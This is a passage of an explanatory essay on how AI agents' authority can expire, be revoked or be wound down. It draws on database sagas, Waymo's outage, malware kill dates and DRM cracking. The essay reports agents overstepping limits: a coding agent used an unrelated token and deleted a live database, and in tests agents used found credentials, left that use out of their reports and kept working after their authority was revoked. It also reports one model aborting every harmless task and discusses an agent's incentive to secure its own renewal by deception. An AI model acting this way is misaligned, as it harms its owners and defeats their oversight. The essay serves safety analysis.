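Identity binding requires collecting information about the people who run agents, and that information can leak. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Identifiers can be risky even without a name attached. An attacker could use a log of the services an agent visits to decide which agents to target and where to plant instructions for them.

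The binding between an agent and its owner need not be public. A service could learn only that a real person is responsible, while an authorised party could obtain the name if something goes wrong. South and colleagues favour credentials that let a user disclose only what a transaction requires. A record shop might need to know that the agent is allowed to spend $50, but not its owner's address.

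The Chinese system is designed to hide the owner's name from every business while keeping it available to the state. A leak from either government body alone would not connect an agent to its owner's name. But He and colleagues concede that this protection is institutional. Both bodies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority with power over both from improperly combining their records. The owner is not told about a trace, and no single body can audit both halves of the process. The centre can also link all of an owner's agents to one another. Businesses can combine their records of an agent too, because its public address is the same everywhere. If the agent books appointments for one household, those records may be enough to identify the owner.

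A cryptographic threshold scheme could provide a stronger barrier. Several parties each hold part of a key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal a name. He and colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better than their own design, but they object that managing the keys nationally would be difficult, that a legitimate trace could fail if too few parties were available, and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway. The last objection is weaker if some of the parties are courts or independent bodies that can refuse.

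He and colleagues conclude that their approach suits only places where businesses threaten privacy more than the state does and where courts credibly constrain the tracing authority. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions. They note that registration is voluntary, which currently limits the intrusion. But a voluntary scheme becomes hard to avoid if most useful services require it.

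Hiding the owner's name also harms victims. If the hobbyist's agent defrauded a collector, the collector would have to start a legal process just to learn the hobbyist's name. He and colleagues defend this by arguing that any tool that let victims identify owners would also serve the businesses from which the system is meant to protect owners.

For an abandoned agent, however, the collector may not need a name. An intermediary with the hobbyist's contact details could forward a complaint to her and report only whether she replied. She could then stop the agent without revealing who she was. If she never answered, the email company would at least know that its warning had gone to a person and not to the agent.

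## What an agent should do when its authority lapses mid-task

An agent can lose its authority partway through a job, because a credential has expired, heartbeats have stopped or somebody has revoked its access. Suppose one of the small record shops has its own agent, which is moving customer records to a new system in six steps:

1. Lock the old records so that nobody can change them during the move.
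2. Copy them to the new system.
3. Email the customers and ask them to set a password there.
4. Switch the shop's website to the new system.
5. Compare the two sets of records and correct any differences.
6. Delete the old records.

One token covers all six steps, and it expires after step 3. The website still depends on the old records, which nobody can change, so the shop cannot take orders. Customers have received an email about a system the shop isn't using yet.

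### Halting, finishing, undoing and handing over

Halting at once is simple and needs no authority, and it would do no harm if the agent were only reading records. But in this case it leaves the lock in place, and the shop loses sales until somebody notices. Halting is harmful whenever the agent holds something others need, or has completed half of an exchange, such as taking a customer's payment without ordering the goods.

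Finishing the task would reopen the shop at step 4. But the owner may have let the token expire because she had decided against the new system, in which case step 6 would destroy records she meant to keep. Deleting, paying and publishing are the riskiest steps to finish without authority because they are hard to reverse. A general right to finish would also make the end date meaningless, since an agent could extend its authority by taking on longer jobs.

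The agent could undo its work by releasing the lock and deleting the new copy. However, some customers may already have set passwords or corrected their addresses in the new system, and they would lose those changes. Undoing work is harmful when other people have already acted on it.

Handing over means passing the job to somebody with authority, along with a record of what the agent has done. This suits decisions such as whether to go ahead with the move, but it can be slow. If the token expires at night, the shop stays closed until morning, and if the owner has abandoned the agent, nobody takes over.

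The agent should probably release the lock, leave both sets of records alone and tell the owner. The shop could then sell from the old system while she decides. But the database will reject the agent's request to release the lock, because the token has expired.

### Compensating actions

Database designers faced a similar problem with long jobs. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) splits such a job into smaller transactions, each of which either takes effect completely or not at all. Every transaction T has a compensating transaction C that undoes its effect. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order. For the shop's agent, the sequence would be

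T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

| Step | Compensating action | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lock the old records | Release the lock | Sales lost in the meantime |
| 2. Copy the records | Delete the copy | Changes customers made to it |
| 3. Email the customers | Send a correction | Customers' time and trust |
| 4. Switch the website | Switch it back | Orders that exist only in the new system |
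| 5. Correct differences | Put back the earlier values | Decisions people based on the corrected records |
| 6. Delete the old records | None without a backup | The records |

A compensating action is meant to make up for an effect, but it may not return everything to its earlier state. Other people can see and use the results of each step while the saga is running, so customers can change records that the agent later deletes. A step with no compensating action should come as late as possible, as step 6 does here.

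Sagas also assume that the system still has permission to run the compensating actions after a failure, but an agent whose token has expired no longer has that permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes sagas as well established in distributed systems but not enough to determine what an agent is authorised to do. It recommends keeping a record of any request whose outcome is unknown, along with the authorisation the agent used to send it.

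Such a record matters when authority ends while a request is in progress. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) consider a case where a service pays an approved refund but its confirmation gets lost. The person behind the job loses permission to issue refunds before a replacement program takes over. Sending the request again could pay the customer twice, while treating it as failed could leave a completed refund unrecorded.

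They tested four recovery rules in 42 simulated cases each on two systems for running long jobs, with the same results on both. A rule that simply resent the request reported 27 successes, but 12 of these involved more than the one refund allowed. A rule that checked for current permission before resending prevented new refunds after revocation, but still produced six duplicates where permission remained. The only rule that passed every case looked up the earlier request and never sent another. It confirmed 21 refunds, correctly denied 15 and left six marked as unknown.

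The lookup still worked after revocation because Marla and Bhatnagar gave the program a separate, read-only right to check past requests. The tests were scripted and used no language model, and the same team wrote the rules, the simulated payment service and the checker. The tests therefore show that the logic can work, but not that agents would follow it.

### A narrow authority to wind down

The shop's owner could give her agent a similar right to clean up. This wind-down authority would take effect when the main token expired and allow only four things:

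- release the lock that the agent itself placed on the old records
- look up the outcome of requests it has already sent
- save a list of completed steps in one agreed place
- send one message to the owner and one to a named deputy

The agent could not copy more records, email customers, switch the website, delete anything, start sub-agents or renew its own token. Even these four rights can cause harm at the wrong step. If the token had expired after step 4 instead, releasing the lock would let staff change old records that the website no longer used, and the old and new records would no longer match. The owner should therefore decide, for each step, what the agent may do if its token expires after it.

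She has to grant this authority in advance, along with the main token, because she may be unreachable when the agent needs it. The issuer should sign it, and each relying party has to enforce it. The shop's database, for example, would need to accept a credential that can only release one lock. Many services do not offer permissions this narrow. For those, a small program the owner controls could hold the broader permission and carry out the four actions on request.

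The authority should last long enough to complete the clean-up and retry after a brief fault. Releasing a lock and sending two messages takes seconds, so 15 minutes would probably be enough for the shop. The authority also has to outlast any outage it is meant to cover. Single-use credentials limit the added risk. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes one that expires quickly and is limited to an exact action, so a thief could not use it twice or for anything else.

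An owner who revokes a token because the agent is misbehaving or a thief has the token should usually cancel the wind-down authority too. A thief could use that authority to release the lock during the copy or send the owner a reassuring message. Something other than the agent then has to clean up. If the lock were a lease of the kind Gray and Cheriton proposed, it would expire without any action by the agent. But if the lease expired during step 2, staff could change records while the agent was copying them.

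Authority could also shrink in stages. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested only in normal markets. In a severe disruption, its owner's system could lower its trading limits, require a person to approve each trade or restrict it to making recommendations. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and its limits shrink before the order goes out, the trading gateway rejects it because version 42 is now in force. Without this check, an agent could get round a wind-down by queuing its remaining steps before its main token expired. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker.

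### When stopping is itself unsafe

Physical machines show why a clean-up plan matters. Drone operators plan for a lost radio link before take-off, and can usually set the drone to return to its launch point, hover or land where it is. None of these is always safe, because the return route might cross a tall building, hovering lasts only as long as the battery, and the ground below might be a busy road. The operator chooses the response that suits the flight, and the drone must be able to carry it out without contact.

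Waymo's driverless taxis had a related problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped at dark traffic lights with hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also hit cellular networks, which may have made the problem worse.

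The cars still had authority to drive but were waiting for a reply, as an agent might wait for its owner to renew a token. An outage at the issuer could leave many agents waiting at once. If 1,000 agents asked for help at the same time, and 20 people each took a minute per request, the last agent would wait 50 minutes. Staggering the expiry dates of credentials would help with ordinary renewals but not with an outage that cuts off every agent at once.

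Stopping is safe only if the agent is in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without further action until somebody arrives. A car in the middle of an intersection has to move before it can stop safely, and the shop's agent has to release the lock. Each needs enough remaining authority to reach its safe state.

The harm from stopping can also grow with the number of machines that stop. Axios notes that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake. Stanford CIS says some of the cars were blocking one another, so clearing them might require moving particular cars first. Similarly, if two agents each held a lock the other needed, their owners might have to decide which agent should release first.

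Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also planned a software update to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Relying less on remote confirmation makes sense for a car at an intersection, but the same change would weaken an agent's tether to its owner, because the agent could keep working for longer after the owner had gone.

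### What agents have done when refused

In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was working in a test environment when its credentials did not match, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Instead of stopping to ask, it found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This wiped the live database and the backups on the volume.

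The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of chaos. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane and the infrastructure provider said the data had since been restored. Most of the public account comes from Crane's post, so the agent's reasons are uncertain. Still, expiry offers little protection if the agent can reach a more powerful credential.

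The closest controlled test is in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026). Three coding agents each worked on five small projects in which their token had expired or was for the wrong environment. Another token, with broad permissions, was in a file the task did not require. Dhuri ran every project under three conditions: with no rules file, with a file of rules for the agent, and with a neutral file of similar length.

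OpenCode, an agent program running a DeepSeek model, used the broad token on the simulated service in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. In three of these nine runs, its final message did not mention using the token. When a rule prohibited using credentials it had not received for the task, no such token reached the service in five runs, though a filter blocked one attempt. Claude Code and Codex CLI never used the found token. In a separate test where a service refused access, the three agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs.

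This suggests that stopping is common but depends on the agent. Dhuri ran each combination only once and turned off the vendors' permission prompts, which might have prevented some of the misuse. The runs with no file and those with the rules file were mistakenly done only behind the filter. Five runs per condition are too few to show that the rule changed OpenCode's behaviour.

An agent that doesn't look for another credential may still waste time and money. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks with and without strict limits on their access. Under the strictest limits, success fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167%. The additional failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions, and few came from agents stopping early. The limits applied from the start and the agents saw only ordinary error messages, so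 the study does not show how they would react if told clearly that their authority had ended.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that a clear statement helps a great deal. Agents built on five models performed tasks under instructions to make changes only while their approval remained valid. Partway through, the approval or a condition it depended on changed, but no technical control stopped the agents from continuing. Some received a notice of the change, some had a tool for checking their status, and others had neither. The table gives the number of runs in which they completed the task without authority.

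| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures for Fable exclude runs that its provider refused to process. The results without a signal look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have detected the change. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the records, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight and Sonnet nine. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it, much more than Sonnet, which checked in only a third of the runs.

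GPT-5.6 Sol was too cautious in a simpler test, where models had to commit or abort and could not check anything again. It aborted all 54 harmless tasks. In a coding test, agents did better when they had a permitted alternative. After a service refused to publish their work to the live system, three of the models published it to a separately approved test system, the fallback named in their instructions, in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The shop's owner could likewise put the wind-down steps in her agent's instructions and have the database repeat them when it refuses an expired token.

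### Why an agent might secure its own renewal

An agent rewarded only for finishing benefits from anything that keeps its authority from lapsing. Suppose the shop's agent scores one point for completing the move and zero otherwise, and has a 90% chance of finishing with a renewed token but no chance without one. Renewal then raises its expected score by 0.9 points, whether or not the owner still wants the move. The agent could get the renewal by asking her honestly, sending her a misleading progress report, or answering the renewal prompt itself. Training that rewards only completion could reinforce the last two behaviours even if nobody intended the agent to value its own authority.

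Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a condition under which this incentive disappears in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. It wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of the value U of its action. Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth nothing. If the human knows U and permits the action only when U is positive, letting the human decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

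E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never gains by disabling the switch. It does strictly better by deferring if the action might turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the robot caring about the human's interests, being uncertain about them and expecting the human to decide well.

A lapse is weaker evidence than a decision, because the owner may simply have forgotten to renew. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that she still wants the move, and f the chance that she forgets to renew even though she wants it. Finishing gains her G if she wants the move and costs her B if she does not. If an owner who doesn't want the move never renews, an agent acting in her interests should accept the lapse when

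p × f × G < (1 − p) × B

Suppose G is 10 and B is 20. An agent that is 90% sure she wants the move should accept the lapse if f is below about 22%, while one that is 99% sure should accept it only if f is below about 2%. If the chance of missing a weekly check-in is 5%, as assumed earlier, the more confident agent would carry on after one miss but stop after three independent misses, which are far less likely. A wrongly confident agent could therefore override its owner while trying to help her, which is a good reason for services to refuse expired credentials whatever the agent believes.

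Soares and colleagues take a different approach in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on how to build an agent that cooperates when its operators correct it or shut it down. One proposal they examine is to adjust the agent's rewards so that it is indifferent to shutdown. The shop's agent would receive 0.9 points if its token lapsed after step 3, the same as its expected reward from a renewal. If the reward for a lapse were smaller, the agent would still gain by securing the renewal, and if it were larger, the agent would gain by making the token lapse.

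The payment is hard to set because the agent's chance of finishing changes at every step. Soares and colleagues also found that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working or build it into agents it creates. The shop's agent might not forge a renewal, but it would have no reason to report a broken expiry check or give its sub-agents an end date. It would also have no reason to release the lock unless the payment depended on it.

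## Kill dates and kill switches in malware

Malware is software written to spy on, damage or exploit other people's computers. It has a long history of running where its authors can't easily reach it. Some authors built in limits, and others lost interest while their programs were still spreading. Worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer, are especially informative because they can keep going for years without instructions.

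*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation of Cyber Weapons* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveyed the limits built into malware released since 1982. With a passive control, the program checks its surroundings, such as the date, and acts on what it finds. This resembles expiry and works without a connection. With an active control, somebody sends the program a command. This resembles revocation, and needs both a connection and a person who still wants to send the command.

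The survey covers malware chosen for having such controls, so it can't show how common they are. Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) quotes Liam O Murchu of the security company Symantec calling end dates "very unusual" in finished malware. He said malware writers sometimes use them in tests to keep a new program from spreading and attracting attention.

### Built-in end dates

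Several worms of the early 2000s had end dates. Raymond and colleagues list Code Red II, which stopped on 1 October 2001, Welchia, which stopped on 1 January 2004, and MyDoom, which stopped spreading on 12 February 2004. Welchia tried to remove a rival worm and repair the computers it reached, so its author may have wanted it to stop once that work was done.

Sobig, a worm that spread by email in 2003, went through six versions. Most had an end date, and a new version usually appeared around the time the old one expired. The last version stopped spreading on 10 September 2003. Investigators never publicly confirmed who wrote Sobig or why it had end dates, but the pattern suggests that the author used them to retire old versions so that new ones could replace them.

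Stuxnet, which sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, seems to have had end dates for a similar reason. According to Symantec, an early version, Stuxnet 0.5, stopped spreading on 4 July 2009. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Version 0.5 Targeted Crucial Valves* notes that version 1 had been created just 12 days before. The later version stopped spreading on 24 June 2012, and one of its methods of spreading had expired a year earlier. *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, on Kaspersky's Securelist site, infers that the attackers planned to have retired or replaced it by June 2012.

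Stuxnet's 2012 end date stopped only its spread. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist quoted by TechNewsWorld, described the worm as "more like neutered, rather than dead", because a copy that had already infected a centrifuge would go on damaging it. He also thought antivirus companies had largely stopped the worm within a month of its discovery in 2010. If so, the end date worked as programmed but prevented little further spread.

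Stuxnet was also supposed to delete itself from a USB drive after three infections and from a computer after 21 days, but Raymond and colleagues report that neither limit worked. It escaped from Natanz and infected computers in several countries, which led to its discovery.

In Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, says he believes that Stuxnet had a "time to live" that failed, perhaps because many computers running unlicensed software had their clocks set years back. The interview appeared before June 2012, so he can't have meant the final end date. He may have meant the 21-day limit, but a wrong clock would not necessarily disrupt a count of days. A simple programming error seems at least as likely an explanation.

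The Morris worm of 1988 had a limit on its spread that failed because of poor testing. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but its author made it skip the check one time in seven to make it harder to remove. He underestimated how fast it would spread, and it slowed much of the early internet.

SecurityWeek reported that Duqu, spyware related to Stuxnet, had a lifespan of 30 days. When the lifespan is counted from each infection, copies expire one by one as they age, while a calendar date stops them all at once. But if the malware is still spreading, every new copy gets another 30 days. The same problem arises when an agent gives each sub-agent a fresh hour of authority.

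### Why states limit their tools

States have legal reasons, which most criminals can ignore, to limit their malware. Raymond and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Military Academy and one at US Cyber Command, argue that the law of armed conflict applies to malware. Under that law, an attacker must avoid targeting civilians and keep incidental harm in proportion to the expected military advantage. A worm that spreads without limit can easily break both rules.

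Clarke thinks Stuxnet had "the feel" of something Washington lawyers had reviewed. He takes its narrow targeting and its time to live as signs that the US government built it. The government has not confirmed this, and the White House declined to comment on intelligence matters when the magazine asked.

Limits can also make planners willing to use a weapon. The Hudson Institute cites media reports that American planners decided against some cyberattacks on Serbian networks in the 1990s and Iraqi networks in 2003 because the code might spread across the internet. One general said they feared disabling cash machines in Paris. A reliable kill date would have reduced that risk, although a worm can do a lot of damage before it expires.

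Secrecy is another reason, since fewer copies mean fewer chances of discovery. However, Raymond and colleagues warn that very precise controls can give investigators clues about the target and the attacker. An operator who cares mainly about secrecy might therefore prefer malware that does not spread by itself.

### Commands to remove malware

The operators of Flame, another spying program aimed at Iran, could send a command that wiped it from infected computers, and they did so shortly after researchers discovered it in 2012. SecurityWeek describes this as an effort to remove every trace. The command came too late to hide Flame, because researchers already had copies. It also only worked on computers that were in contact with the operators.

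Police used a similar method against Emotet, a criminal botnet, which is a network of infected computers under common control. In January 2021, police from several countries seized Emotet's servers, and German police used them to send out a replacement file that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April from the computers that had received it. The uninstaller left behind any other malware that Emotet had brought in. People with the skills and code to rebuild Emotet were still free, and by November criminals were building a new network.

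### Outside conditions that stopped it

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals, and demanded payment to unlock them. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry tried to contact a meaningless web address that nobody owned, and any copy that got an answer shut down. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, triggered this shutdown unintentionally when he registered the address to track the worm.

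WannaCry's developers may have intended its kill switch to detect analysis, and they probably did not intend it to keep the malware under their control. Researchers often study malware on isolated machines that answer every request, so a reply from an address that should not exist may have been a sign that somebody was examining the program. Raymond and colleagues describe similar precautions in other malware, some of which shuts down or deletes itself when it detects analysis.

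The accidental kill switch worked well where copies of WannaCry could reach the address. Copies on networks that blocked the address kept running, because WannaCry continued if it got no reply. A heartbeat that ties an agent to its owner has to stop the agent when no reply comes. Altered versions of WannaCry that ignored the address soon followed, and some were still circulating years later, although many of these could no longer encrypt files.

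SUNBURST, a back door that attackers hid in SolarWinds software updates, also had a shutdown condition that outsiders could trigger. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In December 2020, Microsoft, the security company FireEye and the domain registrar GoDaddy took control of a web domain that SUNBURST contacted. They changed where the domain led, which made many copies shut down permanently. The attackers had probably included the condition to avoid detection rather than as a kill switch.

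This disabled copies that were still contacting the domain, but it did not remove the attackers from networks where they had already set up other ways in. Similarly, revoking an agent's token does not cancel the jobs it has already queued.

### When nobody set a limit

Most versions of Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, had no rule about when to stop. Raymond and colleagues note that the first version did limit where it spread, avoiding computers with Ukrainian keyboard settings. It also had a start date, 26 November 2008, after which it tried to fetch more code from its operators' servers. An industry group blocked many of the addresses it used for this, and the worm's operators made little use of the network of infected computers. Separating the worm from its operators did not stop it, and security companies were still finding infected computers more than a decade later.

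PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and Chinese espionage groups have used it since about 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda released a version that spread by USB drive, which its operators later seem to have abandoned by choice. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says that the Chinese government paid the group to develop this version, so state backing does not guarantee that malware will have a built-in limit.

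Every copy of this PlugX worm took its instructions from a server at one fixed internet address, which the French security company Sekoia found was no longer in use. SecurityWeek reports Sekoia's theory that the worm had infected too many computers for its operators to manage through that server, but this is only an inference. An FBI affidavit from December 2024 describes Mustang Panda as still using this version of PlugX, so the group may have lost the server while still wanting to use the worm.

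Either way, the worm kept spreading. Copies regularly contacted the address but had no code to make them stop if they got no answer. If PlugX had deleted itself after 30 days without an authentic reply, most of the connected copies would have disappeared within a month of the operators' departure.

### Whoever holds the address holds the botnet

In September 2023, Sekoia acquired the address for $7. Its report, *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), states that over the next six months more than 2.5 million different internet addresses, in over 170 countries, contacted the server. Between 90,000 and 100,000 did so on a typical day.

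These are counts of IP addresses, not computers. PlugX gave its victims no unique identifiers, several computers can share an address, and one computer's address can change. SecurityWeek reports an average of 20,000 new infections a day, but that figure is also hard to trust. The six-month total works out at about 14,000 previously unseen addresses a day. Because the number active each day stayed near 100,000, many of those addresses must have belonged to computers that Sekoia had already counted or that soon stopped connecting.

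Sekoia could have sent commands to all these computers, and so could anyone else who had acquired the address first. The new holder doesn't need to break into anything, because the infected computers contact the address by themselves. Aimé and Meslay warn that "a dead botnet might not be truly dead", and say the same cheap takeover method had worked in other cases.

Stuxnet 0.5 was less exposed to this. Symantec found that the malware's four control servers were either offline or controlled by an unrelated party that had registered the old addresses. But Stuxnet 0.5 had stopped contacting them on 11 January 2009, almost six months before it stopped spreading. This end date on the control channel protected the remaining copies from a later takeover, but it also prevented anyone from using those servers to recall them.

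An abandoned agent could have the same weakness. If the hobbyist's agent fetched its instructions from a web domain and she stopped paying for it, a stranger could register the domain and direct the agent, which would still have access to her email account and card. The agent should therefore accept only instructions digitally signed by its owner.

### The PlugX clean-up

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent this command to every computer that contacted the server, but that would have changed other people's computers without permission. Sekoia left the decision to each country's authorities, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

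Sekoia had developed a second method, which could clean an infected USB drive if it was plugged in at the time. This required running new code on victims' computers and moving files on their drives, so the campaign mainly used the simpler command. Neither method could reach computers that never went online or drives that weren't plugged in, and a single such drive could reinfect a clean computer.

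Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for Sekoia's records and 22 were interested in cleaning up, but only 10 went ahead. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie supervised the work. By late December 2024, the campaign had sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses. That is almost 11 messages per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because infected drives brought the worm back.

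In the United States, the FBI worked with French police, who by then had access to the server. The FBI tested the deletion command and, from August 2024, obtained nine successive warrants to use it. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* says that at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and that many computers were still infected in December 2024. Addresses can't be compared directly with computers and networks, but the clean-up was clearly incomplete.

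It also took 15 months from Sekoia's purchase of the address to the end of the American operation, even though the worm came with a working removal command. Most of the delay seems to have been legal and administrative. Someone who finds an abandoned agent could face a similar problem, because they may not have the legal right to stop it even if they are able to.

The clean-up was possible only because PlugX did not properly verify who was sending it commands. If it had, a criminal could not have taken it over, but Sekoia and the police could not have used its deletion command either. Similarly, if an agent requires its owner's signature on every command and the owner disappears, nobody else can command it to stop unless she has given a friend that power.

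### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Known cases of malware are a biased sample, because researchers can study only the malware they find, and a program that deleted itself on time may have left nothing to find. End dates could therefore work more often than the known cases suggest. Altered copies can also escape notice, so known cases can't provide a reliable estimate of how often end dates succeed or fail.

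Malware also runs on stolen resources. PlugX needed no payment card, no accounts of its own and no model provider, so nobody could stop it by refusing a payment or cancelling a key. The rented version of the hobbyist's agent needs all three. The home version depends on fewer outsiders, but a large model needs much more memory and computing power than a typical worm, so it is harder to run unnoticed on somebody else's machine.

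Most agents do not copy themselves either. The hobbyist's agent is a single program unless somebody makes it copy itself, whereas PlugX's operators apparently had more copies than they could manage. Agents that start many sub-agents or replicate on their own would be more like PlugX.

People also respond differently to malware than to abandoned agents. Antivirus companies look for malware, and victims who find it have good reason to remove it. An abandoned agent may be doing ordinary work under a valid account, which antivirus software is not designed to flag.

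The malware described here follows fixed instructions. Stuxnet could not look for a way round its end date, so a person would have had to change its code to keep it running. Redmond Magazine's *Stuxnet Powers Down* (2012) reports that experts considered this possible but difficult. An agent that can write code and search for credentials might get round a limit without a person's help, as the one at PocketOS did when it found a more powerful token. An end date in such an agent's program is therefore weaker evidence that the agent will stop than one was for Stuxnet.

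## Software activation and the record of cracking

Sellers of commercial software use digital rights management (DRM), software that limits what people can do with a copy, to stop copies that nobody has paid for from running. The user often wants the copy to keep running, whereas the owner of a computer infected with malware usually doesn't want the malware to run at all. Sellers' experience with DRM is therefore a better guide than Stuxnet or PlugX to what happens when the person who controls the machine wants to remove a tether.

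### How activation works

Suppose the hobbyist buys a program that cleans up old concert recordings. Activation ties her copy to her computer as follows:

1. She types in a licence key, a string of letters and numbers that came with her purchase.
2. The program turns details of her hardware into a short code, or fingerprint, and sends it to the seller's server with the key.
3. The server checks that the key is genuine and that she hasn't used it on too many machines. It returns a digitally signed licence that contains the fingerprint and often an end date.
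4. Each time the program starts, it checks the signature and the date, and compares the fingerprint with the machine.
5. Before the end date, the program contacts the server for a new licence. If it can't get through, it may keep working for a grace period before it stops.

Only step 3 and the server's reply in step 5 run on a computer the seller controls. Nobody can forge a licence without the seller's secret key. But the program that reads the licence is on the hobbyist's machine, along with the clock and the hardware details, so a signature cannot stop her from altering the program. Sellers can make the program very hard to understand and alter, which slows a cracker down, but the cracker still has the whole program to work on.

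The licence is a lease, and the grace period is a time-limited fail-open rule. If each lasts 30 days and the seller revokes the hobbyist's key the day after a renewal, she can keep using the program for another 59 days by staying offline.

### From Windows XP to Denuvo

Microsoft brought activation to a mass market with Windows XP in October 2001. Home users had 30 days to activate their copies, online or by phone. Large companies got keys that needed no activation, because activating thousands of machines would have been a nuisance. One of these keys leaked before the release, and the exemption let people use it to run unpaid copies without breaking the activation procedure.

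In 2010 Ubisoft required some of its PC games, including *Assassin's Creed II*, to stay connected to its servers even in single-player mode. In March, attackers overloaded the servers, and people who had paid for the games couldn't play them. Crackers released a working copy of *Assassin's Creed II* within about two months, and it needed no connection. Ubisoft had dropped the requirement by 2012.

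Denuvo, an Austrian company now owned by the security firm Irdeto, introduced its protection in 2014 with the football game *FIFA 15*. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the protection uses hardware fingerprints, a limited number of activations and periodic contact with Denuvo's servers. These are ordinary activation steps, but Denuvo made the part on the user's computer unusually hard to alter. PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) found that the list of uncracked games was growing, although Denuvo did not expect its dominance to last. By November 2018, TorrentFreak (2018) judged that no version was invulnerable, even though the company had stopped a Bulgarian cracker known as Voksi.

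Crackers still had to defeat Denuvo one game at a time, and each usually took months. At the end of 2025, pirates found a faster method called a bypass. Unlike a crack, which removes the protection from a game, a bypass leaves it in place but makes it ineffective. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that bypasses produced working copies of protected games on the day of release. But they required users to turn off Windows security features, which deterred some.

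Full cracks became faster too. *Resident Evil Requiem* was the first game released in 2026 to be fully cracked. This took 41 days according to 24tv.ua's *Легендарную защиту Denuvo окончательно сломали* (2026), and under 40 according to Ganesan's *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release* (2026). The anonymous cracker, voices38, claimed the work took only about two weeks.

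At the end of March 2026, 52 games protected by Denuvo remained uncracked, and by 27 April none did, according to the Ukrainian news report *Хакери вперше "зламали" всі ігри з сумнозвісним Denuvo, але є нюанс* (УНІАН, 2026). Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* mentions a few virtual-reality games as possible exceptions. These counts come largely from people involved in piracy, who have an interest in claiming success, but Irdeto has acknowledged the bypasses and promised countermeasures.

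Denuvo also sued voices38 in California on 14 September 2026 over 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that the company wants damages and an order that also covers future games. According to VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*, DenuvOwO, a group that had released many of the bypasses, then disbanded, reportedly because of the case.

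Finding voices38 has been harder. IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026) reports that the court let Denuvo demand records from three companies in October. Discord had a deleted account with no email address, phone number or IP address. Reddit objected and handed over nothing. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, supplied details of seven accounts, with billing and login records from countries including the United States, Brazil, Germany and India. None of this had identified voices38 by 28 November, and Denuvo had asked for 90 more days. The cracker denied owning the accounts and promised to carry on.

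### What a delay is worth

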